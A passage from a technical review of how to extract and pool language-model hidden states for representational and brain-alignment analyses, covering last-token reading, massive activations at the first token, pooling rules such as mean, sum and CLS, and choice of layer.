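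Busigin and Pinter copied activations from successful cases into failed ones and found a two-step process in all twelve models they tested. Attention carries a signal from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward step combines it with the last piece's own vector. The process takes 1 to 5 layers in models that encode relative positions by rotating the vectors used in attention, as Llama does, and 5 to 10 in models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does. In earlier layers, the last piece's vector mostly represents that piece rather than the whole word. The experiments cover only words that the tokenizer could have kept whole, so they don't establish that rare words and names, which it always splits, follow the same process.

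*Model Internal Sleuthing* cites Kaplan and colleagues to justify reading the last piece of each word in 25 models, including BERT. But their evidence comes from causal models. In BERT, every piece can draw on the others, so the last one has no built-in advantage.

The last-piece rule can also fail when punctuation is attached to a word. Hasson Lab's *Getting word embeddings*, a tutorial for predicting brain recordings from GPT-2, uses a podcast transcript with entries such as "middle.", which the tokenizer splits into "middle" and a period. The tutorial keeps a vector for each token, but an analyst who took only the last piece of each entry would represent "middle." by the period's vector. Taking the last piece that contains a letter or digit avoids this.

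### Why the first token's vector is almost constant

A *massive activation* is an extremely large value in a few dimensions of a hidden state, often thousands of times the typical size. Massive activations occur almost only at the first token and at delimiters such as periods and newlines. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, worked out how they arise in Llama and Qwen models.

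1. The causal mask leaves the first token with nothing to attend to but itself. Its only attention weight is 1, so the output is $Wh$, where $h$ is the token's normalised vector and $W$ is a matrix that stays the same for every text.
2. In the early layers, this fixed transformation moves almost any token's vector towards one particular direction, $s$.
3. An early feed-forward step amplifies that direction. In a few dimensions $k$, its output is approximately $\lambda_k (s \cdot h)^2$, with a very large $\lambda_k$. A vector that points along $s$ gets enormous values in those dimensions, and other vectors get almost nothing.
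4. Each layer adds its output to the existing hidden state, so the large values persist until a layer near the end adds similar values of opposite sign.
5. Before each step, the model rescales the vector to a standard length. The few huge values then crowd out all the others, and later layers receive almost the same input whatever the token was.

The first token's update therefore depends on which token it is, but nearly all tokens end up with much the same representation. Sun and colleagues put every token in the vocabulary at the first position and found massive activations for 31,887 of 32,000 in Llama 2 7B, and for over 98 percent in each of seven models. Most exceptions were characters from scripts rare in the training data. The same tokens rarely produced massive activations at later positions.

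Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, reached a similar account from Qwen3-4B. This model has no special start token, so a constant vector at the first position can't simply come from a constant input. In texts from several tasks, ranging from about ten tokens to over a thousand, the spike always appeared at layer 7. From there through the middle layers, the first token's vector had nearly the same length and direction for every text. The two studies also agree on where the spike starts in the larger Qwen3-8B. Shi and colleagues report layer 7. Sun and colleagues, who count attention and feed-forward steps separately, report step 14 of 72, which is the feed-forward step of layer 7.

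Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, explain how a model can recognise the first position at all. Averaging vectors that point in different directions makes the result shorter. If the vectors have length 1 and an expected dot product of $\alpha^2$ with one another, a weighted average with weights $p_i$ has an expected squared length of

$$\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2)\sum_i p_i^2.$$

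This equals 1 at the first position, where the single attention weight is 1, and is smaller wherever attention spreads over several tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B without a start token, the average length of the first layer's attention output was 0.87 at the first position and 0.59 sixty-four tokens later. Later steps can detect and amplify that difference.

Periods and newlines in the middle of a text can undergo the same process. According to Sun and colleagues, their embeddings line up with the scaling weights that the model applies before attention, which makes their rescaled vectors unusually large. Many attention heads (units that each compute their own attention weights) then direct most of such a token's attention to itself. The token is therefore in nearly the same situation as the first token and undergoes the same fixed transformation and amplification.

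### Single words presented alone

An analyst who wants vectors for a list of words may feed the model one word at a time. If the model adds no start token, each single-token word is at the first position.

Peng and colleagues came close to testing this case. They removed the start token from 1,024 texts and compared the vectors at the first position in Llama 3.1 8B. Within two layers, the vectors had converged on one direction, with an average cosine similarity to their mean close to 1. These were the first tokens of longer texts, but later tokens don't affect the first token's vector in a causal model, so the result also holds for the same tokens presented alone.

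What this does to a dissimilarity matrix is an inference, since none of these studies computed one for isolated words. Write the vector of word $i$ as $a_i u + e_i$, where $u$ is the shared direction, $a_i$ is the size of the spike and $e_i$ is everything at right angles to $u$. The squared Euclidean distance between two words is

$$\|h_i - h_j\|^2 = (a_i - a_j)^2 + \|e_i - e_j\|^2.$$

Suppose the spikes are around 2,000 and two of them differ by 1 percent, while the remaining parts have length 10 and are unrelated. The spikes then contribute 400 to the squared distance and the remaining parts contribute 200, so the matrix would mostly reflect small differences in spike size. The remaining parts would hold little beyond the embedding and the contributions of the first few layers, because the later layers received almost the same input for every word. The matrix may therefore contain almost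 no information about the words' meanings, although some information about their identities could survive in $e_i$.

A list that mixes single-token and multi-token words may be worse. A multi-token word read at its last token is not read at the first position, so it usually lacks the spike found there. The largest distances in the matrix would then be between single-token and multi-token words. Because tokenizers keep common words whole, this could look like an effect of word frequency.

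*Model Internal Sleuthing* reports a pattern that fits this explanation, although its inputs were full sentences. In the middle layers of GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, a handful of directions accounted for over 90 percent of the variance in the word vectors. The largest values in Qwen2.5-1.5B were around 8,000, compared with 30 to 40 in Llama 3 8B. Peng and colleagues note that Llama models begin every text with a start token and that Qwen and Pythia models do not. GPT-2's tokenizer doesn't add one by default either. The first word of each sentence would therefore have been at the first position in the three affected families. A few vectors of that size are enough to dominate the variance, so these first words probably explain at least part of the pattern.

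Adding a start token should help, because it occupies the first position and moves the word to the second. In models without such a token, a short fixed phrase before every word should have a similar effect. But filler can have side effects. The Hasson Lab tutorial gives GPT-2 a context of 32 tokens for every word, and fills the gap before the earliest words with token 0, an exclamation mark in GPT-2's vocabulary. For the first word of the podcast, "Act", GPT-2's top prediction was another exclamation mark.

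Models differ in how they behave without a start token. Much of the evidence concerns *attention sinks*, tokens that receive a large share of the attention whatever their content. These tokens usually also have massive activations. Peng and colleagues measured how often attention heads put more than 30 percent of their attention on the first position. Removing the start token lowered this rate from 94 to 89 percent in Llama 3.1 8B and from 87 to 2 percent in Mistral 7B. They attribute Mistral's larger drop to its training, in which later tokens could attend to only a limited stretch of preceding text that often excluded the start token.

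*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) found that a model trained with a start token always in first place lost its attention sink when that token was removed, while a model trained without a start token still formed a sink at the first token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) moved the start token to the sixteenth position, where it still attracted attention, and the ordinary token that replaced it at the front also became a sink. Both the token and the position contribute, and how much each matters varies by model.

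### Sentences read at the final period

Many studies take a sentence's vector from its last token, which is often a period. If that period has a massive activation, the vector will be close to the fixed direction and contain little information about the sentence. This too is an inference, because Sun and colleagues show that periods can follow this path but didn't test the effect on sentence comparisons. A period that attends mainly to itself in early layers may also still gather information from the sentence in later layers.

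Problems are likely to be most visible when only some sentences are affected. If 10 of 100 final periods have a massive activation, 900 of the 4,950 pairs combine an affected sentence with an unaffected one, and those pairs will have by far the largest Euclidean distances. Differences in punctuation could produce the same split, for example if some items end in a period and others in a question mark. The analyst can read the response at the last word instead, but the vector will then reflect that word more heavily.

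### Checking the norms

A simple check shows whether a chosen position has this problem.

1. For every item, compute the norm (the length) of the hidden state at the chosen position, in each layer the analysis will use.
2. Compute the norms of ordinary words in the middle of the same texts.
3. Compare the two. Norms tens or hundreds of times larger at the chosen position indicate massive activations.
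4. Compute the average cosine similarity between items at the chosen position. A value near 1, well above that for ordinary words, means that the vectors are almost constant.

The fourth step matters because a vector of normal length may still be uninformative. Sun and colleagues trained models with different normalisation and cut the largest activation from 3,818 to between 92 and 520, but the attention sinks remained, so a first token can evidently keep its special role without a spike in activation.

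The check also has to cover each layer separately. In the standard transformers that Sun and colleagues studied, the spikes last through most of the middle layers, and in Llama 3 8B only the last step removes them. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (Su, Sun and colleagues, 2026) examines newer models, including Qwen3.5, Kimi Linear and Nemotron-H, that use ordinary attention in only some layers and a substitute that needs less computation in the others. In these models, the spikes peak just before each layer with ordinary attention and can fade in between, so neighbouring layers may give very different results. The peaks fell in nearly the same layers in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Kimi Linear, although their sizes differed.

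### The last position in a chat model

Software for chat models wraps the user's message in a template. The template adds a marker after the message to close the user's turn, and usually several tokens to open the assistant's reply. The last hidden state of the input therefore belongs to one of these template tokens, which in Llama 3's format is a double newline.

The template's last token can carry information about the item because it comes after the item and can attend to it. But it lies outside the target span, and its embedding is the same for every item, so all distances between items are zero at layer 0. In later layers, its vector is used to predict the first word of the reply, so it may reflect what the model is about to answer more than what the item means. That may suit a study of the model's decisions, but it isn't equivalent to the vector at the last word of a sentence in another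 model. If the template's last token is a newline, it could also have a massive activation.

A duplicate start token can shift positions in a way that is harder to notice. *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) describes this error in existing research code for chat models. Many templates already include the start token, and the tokenizer adds a second one by default when it processes the finished text. Every later token is then one place further on than the code expects, so an analyst who wants the last token of "The dog chased the cat" would get the vector at "the" instead of "cat". The error affected templates for Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-3 and Gemma 2. Printing the token at the chosen position for a few items would reveal the error, and switching off the tokenizer's automatic markers fixes it. The printout would also show whether the last position holds padding,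 which programs add to short texts when they process several at once.

### Positional information and brain scores

A model's information about each token's position is separate from the position at which the analyst reads the response. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) tested how much the match with brain data depends on this information. The study used the 243 sentences of the smaller Pereira2018 experiment and recordings from six people. It represented each sentence by the vector of the special first token in eight bidirectional models and by the mean vector over all tokens in eight causal models.

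Parra ran each model twice, once normally and once with its position vectors set to zero, and fitted ridge regressions to the brain data. In the normal runs, scores reached at most 0.65 for causal models and 0.46 for bidirectional ones. Zeroing the position vectors lowered scores by up to 0.4, with larger drops for causal models. It also lowered CKA between the brain data and the best causal model, OPT-2.7B.

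These models' vectors predict brain activity much less well when the position vectors are set to zero, but this doesn't show that word order is what the brain and the models have in common. The models relied on position vectors throughout training, so removing them produces input unlike any the models were trained on, and the drop may partly reflect a general breakdown.

There are two reasons to suspect this. First, without position vectors, a bidirectional model can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog", whereas a causal model keeps some information about order because it processes each word using only that word and the ones before it. If lost word order were the main cause, the bidirectional models should have been affected more, but they were affected less. Second, Kauf and colleagues concluded from their altered sentences that word meanings matter much more for the fit than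 syntactic structure does. Shuffling the words while leaving the position vectors intact, or training models without position vectors from the start, would separate the two explanations better.

Parra used one extraction rule for each type of model and never varied the position, so the study can't show where in a sentence to read the response. The higher scores of the causal models are also weak evidence that they resemble the brain more, because the two types of model differed in how Parra obtained the sentence vector as well as in the direction of attention.

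## Pooling: turning many token vectors into one

An analyst can represent a sentence by one token's hidden state or combine the hidden states of several tokens, for example by averaging across all tokens. Both are pooling rules, and they can lead to opposite conclusions about which items are alike, even with the same model and sentences.

### The common rules

The target span has $n$ tokens, and $h_t$ is the hidden state of its $t$-th token at the chosen layer.

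| Rule | Response vector | What it discards |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | $h_n$ | the other tokens' vectors, except for what attention has carried into the last one |
| Special token | $h_{\text{CLS}}$ | all the item's own vectors, except for what attention has carried into the marker |
| Sum | $\sum_t h_t$ | how the vectors spread around their average, and which came first |
| Mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t h_t$ | the same, and the number of tokens |
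| Position-weighted mean | $\sum_t \frac{2t}{n(n+1)} h_t$ | the spread, and most of the early tokens' contribution |
| Max | the largest value in each dimension | all smaller values, and which token each value came from |

CLS, short for "classification", is the token BERT adds at the start of its input. The position-weighted mean is meant for causal models, in which later tokens' vectors can draw on more of the sentence. In a 12-token sentence, it gives the first token 1.3 percent of the weight and the last 15.4 percent, while the plain mean gives each token 8.3 percent. *CRaSh* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2023) used the position-weighted mean to compare the layers of causal models with CKA.

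Mean pooling ignores the order of the vectors, but the vectors themselves can reflect word order. At layer 0 they do so only through the position vectors, whose sum is the same however the words are arranged, so two sentences made of the same tokens in a different order have exactly the same mean. From layer 1 on, attention has mixed the tokens and the means can differ.

A mean over tokens also gives more weight to words that the tokenizer splits. A rare word split into four tokens counts four times as much as a common word kept as one token. Averaging the tokens within each word first, and then averaging across words, avoids this.

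### A toy example

Suppose a model has two dimensions and three sentences have two tokens each.

| Sentence | First token | Last token | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (0, 2) | (2, 1) |
| B | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (3, 0) |
| C | (0, 4) | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |

The Euclidean distances between the sentences depend on the pooling rule.

| Rule | A to B | A to C | B to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | 2.83 | 0 | 2.83 |
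| Mean | 1.41 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| Sum | 2.83 | 5.66 | 8.49 |
| Position-weighted mean | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.77 |

With last-token pooling, A and C are identical. With mean pooling, A is closer to B than to C, because A and B share their first token and its vector is larger. The position-weighted mean puts A at the same distance from B and C. RSA between the last-token and mean matrices gives a correlation of 0, although both matrices describe the same sentences in the same layer of the same model. Three pairs are far too few for a real analysis, but the calculation is the same for thousands.

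### Sum and mean pooling

The sum is the mean multiplied by the number of tokens. If sentence $i$ has $n_i$ tokens and mean $m_i$, its sum is $n_i m_i$, and the cosine between two sums is

$$\frac{(n_i m_i)\cdot(n_j m_j)}{\|n_i m_i\|\,\|n_j m_j\|} = \frac{m_i \cdot m_j}{\|m_i\|\,\|m_j\|}.$$

The token counts cancel, so sum and mean pooling always give the same cosine matrix. Euclidean distances between sums are different, because the counts remain:

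$$\|n_i m_i - n_j m_j\|.$$

When every item has the same number of tokens, summing instead of averaging only multiplies the whole matrix by a constant, as in the toy example, and RSA gives the same result for both rules. When the counts differ, summing makes the matrix depend on sentence length. Suppose a fourth sentence, D, contains B's tokens twice. Its mean is (3, 0), the same as B's, but its sum is (12, 0), at a distance of 6 from B's sum of (6, 0). Under summing, B is closer to A than to D, even though D only repeats B's tokens.

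The effect can be much larger in real models, whose hidden states tend to share a common direction. Write each mean as $m_i = c + d_i$, where $c$ is the shared part. The difference between two sums is then

$$(n_i - n_j)\,c + n_i d_i - n_j d_j.$$

Suppose the shared part $c$ has length 10, and the sentence-specific parts $d_i$ and $d_j$ have length 1 and are at right angles to $c$ and to each other. The mean vectors of an 8-token sentence and a 12-token sentence are then 1.41 apart. Their sums are 42.5 apart, and the shared part alone would put them 40 apart. A dissimilarity matrix of such sums would mostly reflect differences in sentence length.

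A regression on sums can use length in the same way. Its prediction for item $i$ is $n_i (w \cdot m_i) + b$, so weights along $c$ will predict anything that grows with the number of tokens, possibly including brain responses to longer sentences. Standardising each column of the response table doesn't remove this information, because the factor $n_i$ differs between rows. Scaling each response vector to norm 1 removes it and makes the two rules identical.

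*Pool Me Wisely* (Ennadir, Smirnov and colleagues, 2025) compared the rules in six language models, with results that fit this account. On STS-B, which tests how well a model's similarities match human ratings of sentence pairs, scores for sum and mean pooling never differed by more than 0.002, as would be expected with cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. Accuracy was 1.3 to 4.6 points lower with the sum than with the mean when classifying bank customers' questions, and 3 to 9 points lower when classifying tweets. A classifier receives the full vector, so differences in length can affect it.

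Ennadir and colleagues also derived upper bounds on how far a small change in the input can move the pooled vector. For an input of $n$ tokens, the bound is $1/\sqrt{n}$ times the last token's for the mean and $\sqrt{n}$ times for the sum. They conclude that the sum is better at capturing fine differences, but this doesn't follow for a dissimilarity matrix. When inputs have the same length, summing instead of averaging multiplies every difference between them by $n$, so small differences don't grow relative to large ones.

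The sum has an advantage over the mean when the first token has a massive activation. The mean divides that token's vector by the number of tokens, so a vector with norm 2,000 contributes 200 to the mean of a 10-token sentence and 100 to the mean of a 20-token sentence. The difference in sentence length alone puts the two means about 100 apart. The sums both include the same full vector, so it cancels in the Euclidean distance. Leaving the first token out of the pool removes its effect from both the sum and the mean.

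### How much information the mean loses

Two texts can have the same mean vector even when their token vectors differ. If one text has the token vectors (1, 0) and (1, 0), and another has (1, 1) and (1, −1), both means are (1, 0), so the distance between the means is zero.

Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, measured how often something like this happens in practice. They first scale each text's token vectors so that the mean has length 1. For a pair of texts they then compute two distances. One compares the means:

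$$d_\mu = \tfrac{1}{4}\|\mu_1 - \mu_2\|^2.$$

The other compares the covariance matrices $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, which describe how the token vectors spread around each mean:

$$d_\Sigma = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\text{tr}\big(\Sigma_1 + \Sigma_2 - 2(\Sigma_1^{1/2}\Sigma_2\Sigma_1^{1/2})^{1/2}\big).$$

The score for the pair is

$$\text{SOCM} = (1 - d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma,$$

where SOCM stands for "second-order collapse by mean pooling". It is high when the means are close but the spreads differ, which is when averaging hides a real difference. For the two small texts above, $d_\mu$ is 0 and $d_\Sigma$ is 0.25, so the score is 0.25.

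Hara and colleagues computed the average score over all 499,500 pairs of 1,000 Wikipedia texts. It was 0.396 for BERT and 0.018 for GTE-base, a version of BERT that other researchers had trained further to produce text embeddings (vectors meant for search and comparison). This training is *contrastive*, meaning it pulls the pooled vectors of related texts together and pushes those of unrelated texts apart. Most contrastively trained models in the study scored lower than the model they started from, but the score of all-MiniLM-L12-v2 rose from 0.242 to 0.313.

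The scores are low because the token vectors of a text lie close to their mean in the later layers of GTE-base, so pooling loses little of their spread. Hara and colleagues suggest that this happens because contrastive training optimises only the mean. This closeness also implies that the choice of pooling rule should matter less in such a model.

Most representational analyses use models without this extra training, and for those the result is less reassuring. BERT had the highest score of the twelve models, but the score counts any difference in spread, whether or not it relates to meaning. On a benchmark of 41 text-embedding tasks, models with lower scores tended to do better (rank correlation −0.678), which is some evidence that the loss matters. But there were only twelve models, and contrastive training improves both the score and benchmark performance, so the correlation can't show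 that the loss itself causes worse performance. All twelve models are also bidirectional, so the figures don't apply directly to causal models.

### A disagreement about multilingual BERT

Pooling helped produce two contradictory findings about whether multilingual BERT, a model trained on text in about a hundred languages, represents a sentence and its translation similarly. Singh and colleagues reported in 2019 that the similarity between languages fell from layer to layer, and concluded that the model has no shared representation. Muller and colleagues reported in 2021 that similarity was higher in the deeper layers than in the first ones.

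Del and Fishel (2021), in *Similarity of Sentence Representations in Multilingual LMs*, noticed that Singh and colleagues had taken the CLS vector and compared languages with PWCCA, while Muller and colleagues had averaged over tokens and used CKA. PWCCA is a form of canonical correlation analysis, which finds the directions in two sets of vectors along which the items correlate most strongly. PWCCA then averages these correlations, giving more weight to the directions that account for more of the data.

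Del and Fishel tested both pooling rules with each of three similarity measures, using 10,000 sentence pairs between English and each of five other languages. Similarity fell with depth in only one of the six combinations, CLS with PWCCA. Changing either the pooling rule or the measure made the decline disappear, so someone who varied only one of them would have attributed the decline to that one alone.

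To decide between the pooling rules without relying on any of these measures, they tested how well the vectors could be used to find translations. For each English sentence, they found the nearest of the 10,000 sentences in the other language and counted how often it was the correct translation. With CLS vectors, accuracy was almost zero from layer 0 to layer 4, and even in later layers it was about 0.3 lower than with mean-pooled vectors. In the early layers, the cosine similarity between CLS vectors was close to 1 for unrelated sentences as well as for translations.

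Del and Fishel attribute this to BERT's training, which uses the CLS vector only at the last layer, to predict whether one passage follows another. The training doesn't require the CLS vector to summarise the sentence at earlier layers. A layer-by-layer analysis of CLS vectors therefore partly measures how much information about the sentence they contain at each layer, so the mean of the token vectors is better for comparing layers of this model.

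### Last token and mean in causal models

In a causal model, mean pooling and last-token pooling each have a known weakness. The mean includes the vectors of early tokens, which contain no information from the rest of the sentence, and the last token's vector is biased towards information that helps predict the next token.

*LLM-based Embeddings* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared several pooling rules on 14 tasks, including search, clustering and similarity ratings. The table gives average scores, with all vectors taken from the last layer.

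| Rule | Llama 2 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | 33.05 | 23.93 |
| Position-weighted mean | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| Mean over the second copy of a repeated sentence | 46.54 | not reported |
| Last token, after a prompt for a one-word summary | 43.55 | 41.77 |

The lower two rows show that an analyst can work around each weakness by changing the input. When the model reads the sentence twice, every token in the second copy can draw on the whole first copy, so averaging the second copy's vectors no longer mixes in ones with partial context. The one-word prompt puts the sentence in a template ending in "means in one word:", so that the next token has to summarise it. This raised the last token's average score by 10 points in Llama 2 and 18 in Qwen3, but on one classification task, Llama 2's score fell from 47.01 to 26.08.

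Both methods change the text the model reads, so under the strict definition they present a different stimulus. They help show that the last token's poor results come partly from what the model has to do at that point.

Ennadir and colleagues found that the ranking of the pooling rules reverses when the task changes. In Llama 3 8B, the last token scored 0.017 on the sentence-similarity test and the mean scored 0.624. When the task was to predict the next token of a story, the correct token was among the top ten guesses 90.6 percent of the time with the last token and 56.0 percent with the mean.

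### Averaging over generated text

An analyst can also pool over the tokens the model generates when it continues the text. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, tested this with Qwen3-14B and 1,024 image captions from Wikipedia.

1. They put each caption into a prompt that asked the model to imagine what the scene would look like.
2. The model generated 128 tokens, and they kept the last-layer hidden state of each.
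3. They pooled these states into one vector per caption.
4. They passed the corresponding images through DINOv2, a vision model that had never seen the captions.
5. They used CKA to test whether captions with similar vectors belonged to images with similar vectors.

| Response vector | CKA with the images |
|---|---|
| Mean over the prompt's tokens | 0.184 |
| Best single generated token | 0.291 |
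| Max over generated tokens | 0.351 |
| Mean over generated tokens | 0.410 |

The mean over all 128 generated tokens did better than any single token, even when Wang and colleagues picked the best position after seeing the scores. The results barely changed across five runs with different random choices of words. The mean over the prompt, by contrast, was only about as good as the best single tokens near its end.

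In a search test, generating text helped when the token vectors were averaged, but not when only the last one was used. The test measured how many of a caption's ten nearest neighbours were also among the ten nearest neighbours of its image. The overlap was 12.1 percent for the mean over generated tokens and 7.8 percent for the mean over the caption. It was 2.9 percent for the last generated token and 6.2 percent for the last token of the caption. The limit of 128 tokens often cuts the generated text off at an arbitrary point. One continuation, about a closed power station in Dublin, stops right after the word "Now".

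The comparison between 0.410 and 0.184 changes the text being pooled as well as the pooling rule. The generated tokens lie outside the target span and contain information that the caption doesn't, such as the city and closing date the model recalled for the power station. The result is good evidence that a model's continuation brings out knowledge related to an item, but a study that pools over the continuation analyses the item together with whatever the model added.

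Errors in the added text also affect the match with the images. A weaker model wrote continuations that at one point wrongly placed the same power station in Canada. When Qwen3-14B processed these continuations, averaging over more tokens at first improved the match and then made it worse.

### When averaging changes the score for unrelated data

Averaging smooths out the differences between tokens, which might raise a similarity score even when two data sets have nothing in common. Wang and colleagues tested for this by adding random noise to the mean vectors 100 times and measuring the match with the images each time. The original mean scored higher than the noisy versions when each caption was paired with the correct image, but not when the images were shuffled so that each caption had the wrong one. Smoothing alone therefore doesn't explain the mean's high score.

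This result comes from *debiased CKA*, a corrected version of CKA. With standard CKA, adding noise or shuffling the pairs raised the scores, although neither creates any real correspondence. Standard CKA counts each item's similarity to itself. When there are many dimensions and few items, random vectors are all about equally dissimilar to one another and perfectly similar to themselves, so any two sets of them produce similarity matrices that look alike. Debiased CKA leaves out the self-similarities and adjusts the centering to match.

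A pooling rule can change the amount of noise in the vectors as well as their content, so standard CKA could give the noisier rule a higher score. An analyst can guard against this by using debiased CKA and by recomputing every score with shuffled items.

### A case where the final position did better

Iyer, Koyejo and Shani (2026), in *Compression of Emotion in Language Model Representations*, made the opposite choice from Wang and colleagues. They studied 36,308 Reddit comments. Annotators had given each comment one of 28 labels (27 emotions, such as fear or pride, and "neutral"). To choose an extraction rule, they prompted Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to name the emotion in one word. They then sorted the response vectors into 28 clusters without using the labels, and measured how well the clusters matched the labels, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is a perfect match.

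| Response vector | Match with 28 emotions | Match with 4 sentiment classes |
|---|---|---|
| Final position of the input | 0.171 | 0.129 |
| Mean over the comment | 0.045 | 0.010 |
| Mean over the whole prompt | 0.042 | 0.003 |

The final position is in the chat template, just before the model names the emotion. The task contributed to the result, since the match was only 0.106 when the model read the comments without the instruction.

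Averaged vectors may contain information about emotion even if the mean scores low on clustering. Clustering follows whatever varies most, and averages over a comment's words may vary mostly with its topic. A trained classifier might still detect emotion from the averages, but Iyer and colleagues report classifier results only for the final position. They compared the pooling rules in just one small model and describe the final position as a methodological choice that may not be best for other models.

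### Why the results need not conflict

A simple model shows when each rule should win. Let $z$ be the information the analyst is interested in, such as the emotion of a comment. Suppose the hidden state of token $t$ is

$$h_t = a_t z + e_t,$$

where $a_t$ is how strongly that token carries the information and $e_t$ is everything else in the vector, with variance $\sigma^2$. If the $e_t$ are independent, averaging over $n$ tokens reduces their variance to $\sigma^2/n$ and leaves the information with strength $\bar a$, the average of the $a_t$. The ratio of signal to noise is then $n\bar a^2/\sigma^2$ for the mean and $a_n^2/\sigma^2$ for the last token. The mean is better when

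$$\sqrt{n}\,\bar a > a_n.$$

Suppose a text has 16 tokens, with $a_n = 1$ for the last. If no other token carries the information, $\sqrt{n}\,\bar a$ is 0.25 and the last token is much better than the mean. If every other token carries it half as strongly as the last, $\sqrt{n}\,\bar a$ is about 2.1 and the mean is better. Real token vectors in the same text also share irrelevant content, which averaging doesn't reduce, so the mean's advantage will be smaller than calculated here.

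The best rule therefore depends on where the model has gathered the information the question concerns. In the emotion study, the prompt asks for a one-word answer, which the model has to produce right after the final position, so $a_n$ should be large. A request to imagine a scene has no such position, because the description runs over 128 tokens and the last of them may start a new sentence. Within a prompt, the early tokens can't reflect the words that follow, so including them lowers $\bar a$. In the early layers of multilingual BERT, little of the sentence has reached the CLS marker, so its $a$ is close to zero.

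This explanation fits all the results, but no study has tested it directly. The emotion and image studies also differ in model size, type of text and how they scored the vectors, and any of these could contribute to the contrast. A direct test would keep the model and items fixed and change only what the prompt asks for. If the explanation is right, the final position should do best when the prompt asks for one word, and the mean over generated tokens when it asks for a description.

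Until such tests exist, an analyst can at least check how much the choice matters by computing the dissimilarity matrix once with the last token and once with the mean, then correlating the two. If the correlation is high, the conclusions will probably hold under either rule. If it is low, the analyst needs a reason to prefer one rule other than the score it produces.

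## Layer: how deep in the model the response is read

After the analyst has chosen the input string, token positions and pooling rule, a model with 48 layers still gives 48 versions of every response vector. An item's nearest neighbours can be completely different at two layers. In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) used last-token vectors from Llama 3.1 8B to find the ten nearest neighbours of one news text among 2,047 other texts. The lists from layer 10 and layer 30 had no text in common.

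### What changes with depth

A token's vector starts from its embedding. In most current transformers, each layer then adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it:

$$h(\ell+1, t) = h(\ell, t) + a(\ell, t) + m(\ell, t),$$

where $a$ is the output of the attention step and $m$ the output of the feed-forward step. Neighbouring layers therefore share much of their content.

Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured these additions in Llama 3.1 70B. The first layer's addition was almost at right angles to the existing vector, which they take as a sign that the layer mainly brings in information from nearby tokens. Around the middle of the network, the additions became much smaller relative to the existing vector, and from there on they mostly reinforced features already present.

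Csordás and colleagues also skipped one layer at a time. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network altered later computations, including those at later tokens. Skipping one in the second half still changed the prediction at the current token but had almost no effect on later tokens. They also applied the model's output step to intermediate hidden states to see what next token the model would predict from each layer. Agreement with the final prediction began to rise sharply at about the same depth. The second half of the network therefore seems mainly to refine the next-token prediction. Most of this evidence comes from ten maths problems, though they found similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

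A dissimilarity matrix from the last layer may therefore partly reflect which items lead to similar next words. Two sentences on unrelated subjects could be close together because "the" is likely to follow both.

### Why intermediate layers often score highest

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, tested every layer of several models on 32 tasks that use text vectors, such as classification and clustering. On nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percent, and the best layer was often near the middle.

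Skean and colleagues found that intermediate layers beat the last layer even when each layer's scores were averaged over all 32 tasks. Luck on individual tasks is unlikely to explain this result. Luck is more of a concern when the best of many intermediate layers is compared with the last layer, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be high by chance.

One suggested explanation for why intermediate layers can outperform the last is that the model is trained to predict what comes next. Four image models trained in other ways improved up to the last layer, while a fifth, trained to predict the next patch of an image, did best in its middle layers. This can't be the whole explanation, because BERT isn't trained to predict the next token and its intermediate layers also outperform its last.

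Brain data show a similar pattern. In *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, Antonello and Huth (2024) fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings of five people listening to podcasts. One model used a late layer, one used an intermediate layer and one used both, so that they could measure how much variance each layer explained that the other didn't. The late layers were best at predicting the next word, but they explained less variance than the intermediate layers in nearly every voxel. Antonello and Huth conclude that intermediate layers fit the brain well because they contain features useful for many linguistic tasks. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, lists several other studies in which intermediate layers fit best.

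An early layer is sometimes better than a middle one. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) trained probes to detect social bias from the hidden states of GPT-2 Small and BERT. In a mixed data set where the task was hard enough for the layer to matter, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of eight combinations of model and type of bias, probably because the evidence of bias lay in particular words. The last layer was never the best. An analyst studying word identity or spelling might also do better with an early layer.

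### Compression and re-expansion

The spread of the token vectors also changes with depth. Eliasof (2026), in *How Language Models Compress and Compare*, measured it within single prompts. For each layer, Eliasof subtracted the mean over tokens from every token vector, then computed the covariance between each pair of tokens. If $p_i$ is the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, the *effective rank* is

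$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

It is 1 when all the variance lies along one direction, and $k$ when it is spread evenly over $k$ directions.

In 14 causal models and 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, the effective rank fell to a minimum at an intermediate layer and then rose. Rewording the prompts didn't change which layer had the minimum. In Pythia 410M, the effective rank was nearly the same at every layer before training and the dip developed during training, so the network's architecture alone doesn't produce it. Skean and colleagues had found a similar dip in Pythia's middle layers, which was more pronounced in larger models and much weaker in BERT.

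The low point can come long before the most useful layer. In Qwen2.5 7B, it was at a relative depth of 0.11, about the fourth of 28 layers. Eliasof also tested how accurately the model's intermediate predictions picked out the correct answer at nine depths. Accuracy was highest at a relative depth of 0.74, about layer 21.

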